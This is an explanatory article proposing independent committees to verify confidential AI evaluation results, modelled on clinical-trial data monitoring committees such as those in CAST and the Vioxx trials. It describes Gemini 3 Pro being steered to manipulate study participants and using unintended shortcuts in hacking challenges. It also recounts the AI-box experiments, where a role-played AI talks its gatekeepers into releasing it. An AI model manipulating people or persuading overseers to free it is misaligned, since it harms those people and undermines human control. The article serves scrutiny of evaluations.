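# Independent committees that verify confidential AI evaluation results

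## Why would an AI evaluation be verified in private?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under chosen conditions. Many measure useful skills such as coding. A dangerous capability evaluation looks for an ability that could cause severe harm if misused, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network. Developers, the companies that build the models, run many of these tests, and government institutes and private evaluators run others. The results matter because developers cite them when they argue that a new model is fit for release.

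The public usually gets only a score or a one-sentence claim about an evaluation. The full record of the test run, called a transcript, contains the prompts, the model's outputs, any tools it used and any reasoning it wrote down. Developers rarely publish transcripts in full, sometimes for reasons a fair-minded outsider would accept. But the outsider then has to rely on the word of a company with a product to sell. One solution would be for a few independent people to read the transcripts in private and report publicly whether the claim holds up. Following a single evaluation from beginning to end shows what they would be reading.

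### From a threat to a published claim

In 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested its model Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the threat as a model able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to the point where one could reasonably expect severe harm. The company calls this a Critical Capability Level. It also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to flag that a model may reach that level before the next round of testing.

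Experimenters may not severely harm volunteers, so they can't test for that directly and need a stand-in task. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people through an online platform and recorded each person's opinion on a topic as a number. Then 421 of them discussed the topic with the model, while the other 189 read flashcards with common arguments about it. Afterwards everyone rated their opinion again, and the experimenters checked who was willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

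Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the evaluators didn't try hard enough to find it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI testing institute (UK AISI), lists the usual methods: better prompts, tuned settings, extra training, software tools built around the model, and ways of getting past its safeguards. For the manipulation test, Google DeepMind told the model to argue for a fixed position and gave it a set of manipulative techniques it could choose to use.

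Each conversation leaves a transcript, and grading turns the transcripts and the participants' answers into numbers. Google DeepMind compared opinion changes in the two groups, and an automated grader counted manipulative moves in the model's messages. The company then claimed in its summary table that the model does better than the flashcards but "shows no significant uplift versus prior models and does not reach alert thresholds".

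A reader cannot tell from that sentence alone how many people took part, what instructions the model had, how large an effect would have raised concern, or whether anyone set that threshold in advance. People at the company made each of these choices, and a different choice could have changed the sentence.

The same report contains a small example from another field. Google DeepMind credited Gemini 3 Pro with solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. Its testers made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. On two of the 11, the model had used an unintended shortcut. The company's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have succeeded without the shortcuts, and left the score at 11. This was the cautious choice, and the company disclosed it. Another evaluator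 might have reported 9, and readers who saw only the score could not have known which choice had been made.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list what a reader needs to judge a chemical or biological test, including a sample question and answer, the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the grading method, the number of runs, and the result that would have counted as worrying. They criticize developers for often leaving out such basic details. OpenAI, for instance, turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one for its o3 model. The change may well have improved the test, but outsiders can follow it only if the company documents it.

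### What a fuller account adds

Four months after the one-line claim, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave the public much more information about how Gemini 3 Pro manipulates people. The paper describes nine studies by a Google DeepMind team, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts.

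Participants considered a public policy question, an investment or a choice between two food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal. In one version ("explicit steering"), the experimenters told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it a similar hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. Participants could then act on their views, in part by giving up some of a small cash bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, and the experimenters explained this at the end.

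The study reports its effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after talking to the model with the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Take people who already leaned towards the investment that the model was promoting, or had no preference. After explicit steering, 316 of 644 strengthened that leaning substantially, against 99 of 588 who read cards. That is 49% against 17%, and an odds ratio of 4.76. The other results under explicit steering were mostly a good deal smaller, as the figures from Akbulut and colleagues show (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

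| Topic | Strengthened an existing view | Switched sides | Signed a petition or asked for advice | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

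The model moved people a lot on investments and hardly at all on supplements. In the health studies, the version without explicit steering did worse than the cards at strengthening views (0.73). This may be partly because the health cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, worked unusually well on their own and left less room for the model to look persuasive. Results also differed by country, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries were significant. An overall statement that a model "improves on" a baseline leaves out these differences.

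The count of manipulative tactics depends on transcripts more than any other part of the study. A second language model judged the public policy conversations for eight tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% without it. Using more tactics did not reliably make the model more persuasive, since the two versions often changed minds about equally well.

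The automated judge matched expert labels on 94.8% of clear examples. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version had flagged, its accuracy against human labellers fell to 57.3%. Experts who looked at a small sample agreed with the judge more often than with laypeople, but even that agreement was weak. The 8.8% figure therefore depends partly on what the judge counted as an appeal to fear, and nobody can review that without reading the conversations. Akbulut and colleagues also mention in a footnote that they corrected their results on which tactics were associated with changed minds. Having the data allowed them to discover an error in how they had filtered it.

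This evaluation is far from the most secretive. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) announced the public release of everything needed to run such studies, and the researchers say they aim to release their data too. Other tests allow much less disclosure.

### Four reasons to keep a transcript back

The most obvious reason is that publishing the details could help someone cause harm. If a model answers a question about weapons correctly, the transcript contains the correct answer, and it may also contain the trick that got the model to answer. UK AISI counts both among the sensitive information that evaluators hold, along with methods for removing a model's safeguards. Some sensitive information becomes less dangerous over time. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once everyone has patched it, and a trick for getting past one model's safeguards matters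 less after that model is gone, but a working recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous.

Test questions can also leak. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, and a model that saw a question and its answer in training may repeat the answer without having the skill being tested. The developer's computers could also record the questions during a test, so UK AISI wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests. The questions no longer need this protection once evaluators retire a test, which they often do because models get too good at it. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but Google DeepMind was already relying on a new, harder set, and the model completed none of those.

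Private verification can also protect the people in the transcripts. A volunteer who spends half an hour discussing her politics, savings or health with a chatbot may reveal more than she intends, even if she is identified only by a participant number. Ordinary users could be affected too, since UK AISI suggests building realistic tests from their recorded conversations with AI systems. The need for privacy hardly lessens during a person's lifetime. Consent and careful editing can reduce the problem, but heavy editing may remove passages that a grader relied on.

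The fourth reason is to protect trade secrets. A transcript can give competitors a look at an unreleased model, the software around it, or the way it reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for much more outside scrutiny of AI companies, but accepts that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. This reason should usually fade fastest of the four, because a model that is a commercial secret now may be obsolete a year later. Methods that a developer reuses in later models will keep their value for longer.

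All four reasons are legitimate, but a developer with an embarrassing transcript can cite any of them, and outsiders cannot tell an honest refusal to publish from a convenient one. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a warning, show how far a company can take a technical claim that outsiders do not check.

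### The AI-box experiments

Long before developers published safety reports, a small contest on a mailing list raised the same problem in a simple form. Some people interested in advanced AI believed that a machine smarter than humans would be safe if it were sealed in a computer and could only exchange text with its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought that such a machine would persuade its makers to let it out. His opponents replied that they could always say no.

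So Yudkowsky offered to play the AI. The other player, the gatekeeper, could decide in advance to refuse whatever he heard. They would talk by text for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if he didn't let the AI out. Under the rules Yudkowsky later wrote down, the AI player may lie, plead and threaten within the story but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking. He must let the AI out voluntarily, so tricking him into typing the words of release does not count. Neither player may ever reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

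Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake, and won both times. When a member of the list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky (2002) answered, "Still secret. That's part of the point." He explained that people who read them would say that they themselves would not have given in. He also made the argument from hazard as a joke, saying that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password".

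Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper who gives in posts a message admitting it, digitally signed if possible. This is fairly good evidence of the outcome, because few people would enjoy admitting that they had released the machine after promising not to. Yudkowsky (2002) told the list that his targets were people who could not imagine anything that would persuade them. One honest counterexample is enough to undermine that position, and for this purpose nobody needs to know what persuaded the gatekeeper.

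It is harder to say whether the counterexample was honest. An outsider cannot learn from the gatekeeper's confirmation how firmly he was committed, whether $10 was enough to make him take the game seriously, or whether the winning move was within the rules. The full rules did not exist during the two games. The players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky gives his word that he kept to the rest. A win by one human over another also shows little about what a superhuman machine could do. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

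Even if every confirmation is truthful, unreported games can make the overall record misleading. Yudkowsky later said that he had played three more games, for larger stakes, winning one and losing two, and had never got around to adding them to his page about the experiment. Anyone who relied on that page would have thought he had won two games out of two, when he had won three out of five. Other players have since posted their own results, including Tuxedage in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and these posts have the same weakness because a striking game is more likely to be written up than a dull one.

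Two remedies came up at the time. Hal Finney (2002) proposed that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand to show everyone how determined he was. This would have made the result more convincing without revealing any of the game. Yudkowsky described a variant that others might try, in which a third person reads the chat and decides whether the AI has won by trickery. The chat would stay secret from the public, who would learn only the ruling.

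### Between publishing everything and trusting the developer

A verification committee is an independent group that would read confidential evidence from an AI evaluation and report publicly whether it supports a stated claim. The committee's public statement, called a certificate, would give the claim, the committee's method and its finding. The idea comes from medicine, where data monitoring committees review confidential results during a clinical trial and advise the organisation in charge.

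Some AI researchers already support parts of this idea. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave hazardous details out of their reports, give those details to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. Brundage and colleagues go further and call for auditors with deep access across a company's systems, staff and decisions. Outside evaluators already see confidential material, but no AI committee yet has a full charter like those of medical committees.

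A verification committee could also issue a certificate without judging whether an AI system is safe. Before it was renamed in February 2025, UK AISI thought the science was too young for anyone to certify safety. For the manipulation tests, the committee might certify only that the reported odds ratios follow from the answers on file, and that Google DeepMind had fixed its alert threshold before it saw them.

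## How does a clinical trial data monitoring committee work?

In a typical clinical trial, doctors assign patients at random to a new drug or to a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. The trial is usually "blinded", meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. Patients join over months or years, so results from the first ones come in while others are still enrolling. If the drug is killing people, somebody needs to notice before the trial ends. The same is true if it is saving lives, because the patients on placebo are missing out on it.

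If the sponsor, which runs and pays for the trial, or the investigators, the doctors who treat the patients, monitored the results during the trial, they could undermine it. Suppose a company learns halfway through that its heart drug has no effect on deaths, but that patients taking it happen to spend fewer days in hospital. It could make days in hospital the main outcome, and a chance difference would look like a real benefit. Early results also fluctuate by chance, so a sponsor that sees one bad quarter might abandon a good drug. Doctors who hear that the drug is ahead may stop enrolling patients because some would be given the placebo.

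In *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, gives a less obvious reason for keeping interim results from a trial's sponsor. Trials sometimes need changes midway, for instance when another study reveals a side effect. A sponsor that hasn't seen its own results can make the change without raising suspicion that it is tailoring the trial to them.

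A data monitoring committee (DMC) is a small group of outside experts who review a clinical trial's results on everyone else's behalf while the trial is running. They see the results "unblinded", meaning split by treatment. They then advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, and reveal as little as possible about their reasons.

### From the Greenberg Report to the FDA's guidance

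The idea of a data monitoring committee came out of one very large trial, the Coronary Drug Project. The US National Heart Institute began enrolling patients in 1965 to test five drugs that alter blood fats against a placebo in 8,341 people who had survived a heart attack. The trial had 53 clinics, and nobody was sure how to run one that large, so the institute asked a group chaired by Bernard Greenberg for advice. The group delivered its report in 1967, but no journal published it until 1988.

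*Monitoring Committees* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006) quotes the main recommendations of Greenberg's group. The group thought a board of senior scientists who contributed no data to the trial was "almost essential". It also wanted a way to end a trial early if the answer came sooner than expected or clearly would never come. The institute was to use this power only on the advice of outside consultants.

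The Coronary Drug Project's investigators continued to see the outcome data until April 1968, when its policy board recommended that they stop. A new safety committee reviewed the data instead. It was not very independent by later standards, since most of its first members worked for the institute, the data centre or the trial itself, and only one statistician came from outside. The institute nevertheless adopted the principle for nearly all its later multi-centre trials. Other government agencies followed, and drug companies began to use DMCs widely in the 1990s.

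FDA published draft advice in November 2001 and finalised it in March 2006 as *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*. The 2024 document is a draft revision, which FDA wrote partly because sponsors had begun using DMCs in smaller trials and sometimes having one committee oversee a drug's whole development programme. FDA still marked the revision "Not for implementation" in July 2026, and in September it still listed the 2006 version as final.

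Both documents are advisory. US regulations require a DMC only for certain emergency trials, in which doctors may treat patients who cannot give consent. For other trials, FDA strongly recommends one if the patients risk death or serious harm. But it thinks a committee may be of little use in a short trial, which can end before the members meet.

### Who sits on it

The sponsor usually appoints the members, sometimes together with the trial's steering committee, and pays them. FDA wants doctors who know the disease, at least one statistician, and some people who have served on a DMC before. Members should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. FDA also warns against appointing people with strong views about the treatment, since they may not read the data fairly even if they have no money at stake.

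Independence requirements can be too strict. The people who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that make drugs for it, and FDA accepts that a very rigid definition of independence would exclude them. DeMets and colleagues would allow a committee member from an investigator's university if that person were the best available and the sponsor checked for real conflicts.

*A proposed charter for clinical trial data monitoring committees* (DAMOCLES Study Group, 2005) gives the most thorough advice on size, and considers four or five members suitable for many trials. The study group reviewed the literature on DMCs and on how small groups make decisions, surveyed trials, studied four committees that had faced hard choices, and interviewed experienced members. It found that one person can easily dominate a group of three or four, while some members of a group of twelve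 or more keep their doubts to themselves. The recommended size is a compromise, since one person can still dominate a committee of four. A good chair helps, and the interviewees considered the choice of chair crucial.

### One meeting, step by step

Most DMCs meet once or twice a year. A few weeks before each meeting, a statistician independent of the sponsor combines the patients' outcomes with the list of who received which treatment. This statistician prepares the committee's report but has no vote. A different statistician is a voting member of the committee, so at least one voter can challenge the analysis.

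The report has two parts. The open part pools all the patients and covers matters such as how many have joined or dropped out and which clinics are late with their data. The closed part compares the treatment groups. The DAMOCLES Study Group suggests sending the report at least two weeks ahead and warns that too much detail can hide important patterns.

The meeting begins with an open session, which the sponsor and investigators may attend. They answer questions about slow recruitment or missing forms, and may bring news of other studies. Nobody discusses results by treatment group, even if the trial isn't blinded.

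The outsiders then leave, and in the closed session the statistician takes the members through deaths, side effects and benefits in each group. FDA insists that they see the benefits as well as the harms, because an otherwise unacceptable side effect may be worth bearing if the drug saves lives. The members can ask for extra analyses. Some committees have labelled the groups "A" and "B" to stay neutral, but FDA still treats a comparison under such labels as unblinded, and the DAMOCLES team generally advises against them.

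Sponsors have sometimes stayed for the closed session. At a 2001 public meeting of the FDA, a speaker described a sepsis treatment trial in which the company's vice president for research sat through that session and saw the interim data.

If the members want to talk without even the statistician, they hold an executive session. They try to reach a unanimous view and vote only if they can't. The DAMOCLES Study Group suggests that the chair speak last, to avoid swaying the others, and that the committee keep any vote count from the sponsor. A three-to-two split would suggest to the sponsor that the data had given members reason to disagree.

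Finally, the committee sends its recommendation to the sponsor. The most common recommendation is to change nothing, and FDA considers one sentence enough for this: "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." If the committee wants a change, such as a lower dose or a new warning to patients, it gives its reasons and the minimum data the sponsor needs to decide. It can also recommend pausing enrolment, ending one treatment or ending the whole trial.

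The sponsor makes the final decision. Sponsors almost always accept the committee's advice, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. If they disagree with it, the DAMOCLES team suggests a further meeting led by a senior or outside chair, where the committee may have to reveal confidential data to explain its advice.

### What the charter settles in advance

A DMC's written rules are called its charter. FDA wants every member to agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient joins, because members who wrote the rules after seeing the results could choose ones that led to the answer they preferred. FDA also wants the charter to bar the committee from any role in redesigning the trial after its members have seen unblinded results.

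The template from the DAMOCLES Study Group has ten sections:

| Section | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Introduction | The trial's aims and the scope of the charter |
| Roles and responsibilities | What the committee watches, such as deaths, side effects, recruitment and data quality |
| Before or early in the trial | Whether members comment on the trial plan, and when they first meet |
| Composition | The members, how the group gets its chair, and the role of each statistician |
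| Relationships | Whether the committee advises or decides, what members earn, and which interests they must declare |
| Meetings | How often they take place, whether in person, and who attends each session |
| Documents and confidentiality | What goes into the open and closed reports, who sees them, and what happens to the papers afterwards |
| Decision making | The possible recommendations, the statistical limits, the quorum, and how members reach agreement |
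| Reporting | Who receives the recommendation and how soon, who keeps the minutes, and how to handle a dispute |
| After the trial | Whether members may comment on the published paper, and when they may speak about their work |

The team suggests that members should not use interim results to trade pharmaceutical shares. A sample attendance rule allows a meeting to go ahead at short notice with one clinician and one statistician, as long as the chair is there, but the chair must consult absent members before making any major recommendation. A member who misses three meetings loses their seat. The team also suggests a rehearsal with empty tables, so that members know the report's layout before they see real data.

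The team admitted that nothing in its charter was especially new. It expected written rules to improve decisions because a checklist for reporting trials had already improved published papers. But it had not tested whether committees with charters decide better than those without.

### Who sees what, and when

The FDA draft and the DAMOCLES template together imply roughly this division for a company's trial:

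| | While the trial runs | If the committee wants a change | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee and its statistician | Results by treatment group | The same, with extra analyses on request | The final results |
| Sponsor | Pooled figures and the recommendation | Reasons, with the minimum data needed to decide | Everything |
| Investigators | Pooled figures that the sponsor passes on | The sponsor's decision and any new safety warning | The final results |
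| FDA | The trial plan, the charter on request, and reports of serious unexpected side effects | Safety recommendations, and any unplanned change to the trial before it takes effect | Minutes and interim datasets on request |
| Journal | Nothing | Nothing until the researchers submit a paper | The paper, ideally naming the members and summarising their meetings |
| Public | At most, that a committee exists | Whatever the sponsor or regulator announces | The published paper |

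There are exceptions for urgent danger. A sponsor that learns of an imminent hazard to patients should act first and complete the paperwork afterwards.

A data monitoring committee (DMC) has no regular way to address the public. Even stating whether a trial has a DMC is optional on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of trials. Outsiders mostly have to trust that the members followed rules fixed in advance and that FDA can later check the minutes against the data. A verification committee for AI would need a more public role.

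### When to stop

Checking a trial repeatedly creates a statistical problem. Statisticians often measure the difference between two groups with a z-score, the observed difference divided by the typical size of the differences that chance alone would produce. If a drug does nothing, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of trials. Researchers traditionally accept this 5% risk of a false alarm. They call the test two-sided because it counts large differences in either direction.

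The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single look at the data. More looks raise the risk, because each one could produce a false alarm by chance. DeMets and colleagues put the risk at about 8% with two looks and about 14% with five, if the committee uses the ordinary cut-off each time.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start very high and come down as the data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks and an overall two-sided risk of 5%, the limit at look number k is

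2.04 × √(5/k)

which gives 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. To see the limits at work, take an invented trial of 2,000 patients, half of them on a drug and half on placebo, in which the committee looks after every 400 patients:

| Look | Patients in each group | Deaths on drug | Deaths on placebo | z | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 36 | 2.31 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 400 | 52 | 68 | 1.58 | 3.23 |
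| 3 | 600 | 80 | 108 | 2.22 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 800 | 104 | 148 | 3.02 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1,000 | – | – | – | 2.04 |

At the first look, the drug seems to have nearly halved the death rate, and z is above the ordinary cut-off of 1.96. A committee that used that cut-off would stop the trial and announce a success. Under O'Brien-Fleming limits, the committee continues the trial, and among the next 400 patients there are 32 deaths in each group. The evidence for the drug later strengthens again, and z passes the limit at the fourth look. The committee can then recommend stopping, so that the remaining patients are not given the placebo.

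The early limits look harsh because all the limits in this trial correspond to roughly the same gap between the groups, about 33 deaths. That gap is modest among 2,000 patients, but among the first 400, with 56 deaths in all, it would require a split of about 12 to 44, and very few drugs work that well. At that stage, chance alone would push z past 4.56 in either direction only about once in 200,000 trials.

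Strict early limits also make it less likely that a trial will stop on incomplete data. The first results rest on few deaths, and some clinics will not have sent in their reports. Doctors may not yet know how long a benefit lasts or which side effects appear later, and if the trial stops early, they may never find out. The strict early limits raise the final limit only from 1.96 to 2.04, so a drug that works needs only slightly stronger evidence at the end.

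FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Committees may also recommend stopping for futility, when the trial has little chance of showing a benefit even if it runs to the end. The DAMOCLES Study Group treats every statistical limit as a guideline, because a single z-score cannot reflect side effects, data quality or the results of other trials.

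### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well. Many doctors assumed this would save lives and were already prescribing encainide and flecainide, although no trial had shown that such drugs prevented deaths. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), successor to the National Heart Institute, funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test this assumption and planned to enrol 4,400 patients.

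*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (DeMets and Friedman, 2006) describes what the monitoring board did at each meeting. The board first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began. The investigators had planned to test only for benefit, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The board thought 5% was too lenient and recommended 2.5%. It also added a limit for harm, though hardly anyone expected to need it. The board called this limit advisory because it wanted to be free to act before the results reached it.

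The committee saw the first results in September 1988. They covered 1,147 patients, with the two groups labeled "Drug X" and "Drug Y". There had been 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. The members did not ask which group was which. The 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the members expected over the whole trial, and the members decided to wait six months for the next meeting.

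This looks like a bad mistake, since Y was the real treatment and the count had crossed the advisory limit for harm. But the count was badly out of date, because the database was missing seven of the ten deaths on placebo. DeMets and Friedman report that complete data from the clinics would have shown 10 deaths on placebo and 22 on treatment, which would not have crossed the limit. If the board had stopped the trial then, it would have been right about the drugs, but its evidence would have weakened as soon as the clinics sent in the rest of their data. With better-run data collection, the board might not have had to make this choice.

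The gap kept growing, and in late January 1989 the trial's data centre warned the sponsor, NHLBI. NHLBI staff saw unblinded figures on February 13, before the board, which learned them in a conference call on March 2. The board asked the data centre to confirm that nobody had mixed up the treatment codes, and had every clinic search for unreported deaths. Under FDA's present advice, a company sponsoring a trial could not see the results before the board, but DeMets and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a government agency with no commercial interest should face the same restriction.

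On April 16 and 17 the board met and found that the figures held up. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the counts for encainide and flecainide together:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6–4.5) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7–8.5) |

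That is about one extra death for every 21 people who took the drugs, over an average of ten months. The board recommended stopping both drugs after only about 15% of the expected events had occurred. It told NHLBI the same day, and the investigators heard the next day. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden learned immediately, and the public learned soon afterwards, because so many patients outside the trial were taking the same drugs. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the preliminary report in August. The final count, which added late reports and included eight people whom doctors had revived after a cardiac arrest, was 63 against 26.

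CAST also shows why limits for harm should be less extreme than limits for benefit. The 33 and 9 events give a z of roughly 3.7. An O'Brien-Fleming limit would have been above 5 that early in the trial, so a board that applied it equally to harm would have had no statistical signal to stop. CAST's board had chosen a less extreme limit for harm, and the combined results for all three drugs had crossed it.

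In 1989 the board let the trial continue with moricizine alone, because few patients had taken it and its results were slightly favourable. Until then, every patient had taken a real drug for a short period before random assignment, so nobody could tell whether the drug had caused any deaths in those first days. Now half the new patients began on placebo. By April 1991, 12 patients had died on moricizine in the first two weeks and 3 on placebo. The board unblinded itself, decided that the numbers were still too uncertain, and arranged to meet again in three months instead of six. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the chance that the main trial would show a benefit had fallen below 10%. The board recommended stopping, and late reports brought the final count to 17 to 3.

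## How have data monitoring committees failed?

CAST's sponsor had no drug to sell. A company testing its own product has much more to lose from bad results, and it usually picks and pays the committee.

Some committees in company trials have failed because their members were too close to the sponsor. Others did their work properly, but the sponsor ignored or bypassed them. Better members would not have prevented this second kind of failure.

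### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Merck developed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, as an arthritis painkiller that would be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Its VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, one of the older drugs, and had no placebo group. When the trial ended in March 2000, patients on Vioxx had had five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen. The FDA did not change the drug's label until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, as evidence grew that it caused heart attacks.

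VIGOR's five-member monitoring committee had seen signs of trouble while patients were still taking the drug. The American broadcaster NPR investigated the committee in 2006, and a medical blog post, Health Care Renewal's *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), quotes NPR's findings. NPR found that the gap in harmful events between the two groups had widened as the trial went on. Three outside experts told NPR that, in retrospect, the committee should have stopped the trial early. One was Curt Furberg, who co-wrote the history of monitoring committees with DeMets.

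The committee replied that it could not tell whether the gap arose because Vioxx was causing heart attacks or because naproxen was preventing them by making blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group that could have separated these explanations. Furberg answered that there was no good evidence that naproxen protected the heart this way.

The uncertainty was real, but it mattered less to the patients in the trial than to anyone deciding whether Vioxx was dangerous in itself. Under either explanation, patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks than they would have had on the other drug. The committee could still have judged that a gentler effect on the stomach was worth the risk, but it gave NPR a different defence.

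At its last meeting, in December 1999, the committee decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but it asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait, but the committee's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted. Merck then proposed to analyse only the heart problems reported to it by a cut-off date one month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed.

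Because of that date, Merck left three of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx out of its article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The omission made the risk look about four times as high as on naproxen, instead of five times. Either figure should have worried a careful reader, but the omission favoured Merck and readers could not have known about it.

A researcher named Schnitzer, who had run trials of all the major drugs in Vioxx's class, gave a different account to Pharm Exec, a trade magazine. He said the committee had decided during the trial that it needed to look at heart problems, and had set the cut-off date itself. The two accounts are compatible if Merck suggested the date and the committee adopted it. Schnitzer was also leading trials for a French company that had recently made a deal with Merck, so he was not a neutral witness. In both accounts, the decision about how to count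 heart attacks came after the committee had seen worrying results, and a charter should rule out such late decisions.

### The chair's ties to Merck

When Weinblatt became chair in 1999, he and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock. Soon after he accepted the cut-off date, he signed a contract to sit on a Merck advisory board for 12 days over two years, at $5,000 a day. A first cheque for $15,000 followed a few weeks later. The committee had held its last formal meeting by then, but some patients were still taking their drugs.

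Weinblatt told NPR that he had used his independent medical judgment throughout and deeply resented any suggestion of a conflict, because the committee "had completed its task". Furberg said the contract "just looks bad" and thought it could look like a reward for loyalty.

A Merck employee also attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. Merck's lawyer said that her presence had not stifled discussion. That may be true, but any member who wanted to stop the trial of Merck's drug had to argue for that in front of a Merck employee.

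None of this proves that money or company pressure changed the decision. Honest doctors with no Merck shares might also have let the trial continue, since the naproxen explanation was at least possible. But outsiders have no good way to find out, because a Merck employee wrote the minutes, the obvious place to look for signs of pressure.

The VIGOR trial predated FDA's guidance on data monitoring committees. Under the current guidance, Weinblatt's consulting contract would be a problem, and the Merck employee would have to leave before the closed session.

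Another Vioxx trial, protocol 078, had no data monitoring committee. Psaty (2008) describes how Merck revealed this after FDA raised questions in December 2001 about deaths in the trial. Merck did not take those questions to an ethics board. The company had used an "on-treatment" analysis, which leaves out deaths after patients stop taking the drug, and this had made the risk of death look smaller. A committee with the full data might have asked about the omitted deaths.

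### The LIGHT trial of Contrave

Contrave combines two older drugs, naltrexone and bupropion, to help people lose weight. Early trials found small increases in blood pressure and heart rate. Two other weight-loss drugs had already left the market because they harmed the heart, so the FDA would not approve Contrave until its maker, Orexigen, ran a heart safety trial.

*Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports what happened to the LIGHT trial, which had 8,910 patients at 266 American centres, half of them on placebo. The investigators counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease, and compared the groups using a hazard ratio, the rate of these events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. A ratio below 1 means the events occurred at a lower rate on the drug.

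The full trial would take years, so the FDA agreed that Orexigen could apply for approval after about 87 of the planned 378 events if the results ruled out a doubling of the risk (a hazard ratio of 2). The trial would then continue to 378 events to rule out a hazard ratio of 1.4.

This meant Orexigen had to see results from a trial that was still running, which a sponsor normally should not do. The company, the monitoring committee and the academics leading the trial therefore agreed on strict rules. A small team at Orexigen would use the results to apply for approval and take no further part in the trial. Orexigen's business leaders and everyone running the trial would stay blinded, and FDA promised to keep the results confidential too.

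The committee handed over the results in November 2013. There had been 59 events on placebo and 35 on Contrave, a hazard ratio of 0.59. Contrave seemed to have cut the risk by 41%, when FDA had only wanted to know that the drug didn't double it.

There were good reasons not to trust this result. The z-score for 59 events against 35 is about 2.5, while an O'Brien-Fleming limit would be above 4 that early in a trial. Cardiovascular disease had killed 19 patients assigned to placebo and 5 assigned to Contrave, but most of that gap came from people who had already stopped taking their pills, of whom 12 in the placebo group and 1 in the Contrave group had died. A drug is unlikely to protect people who are no longer taking it, so chance is the more plausible explanation.

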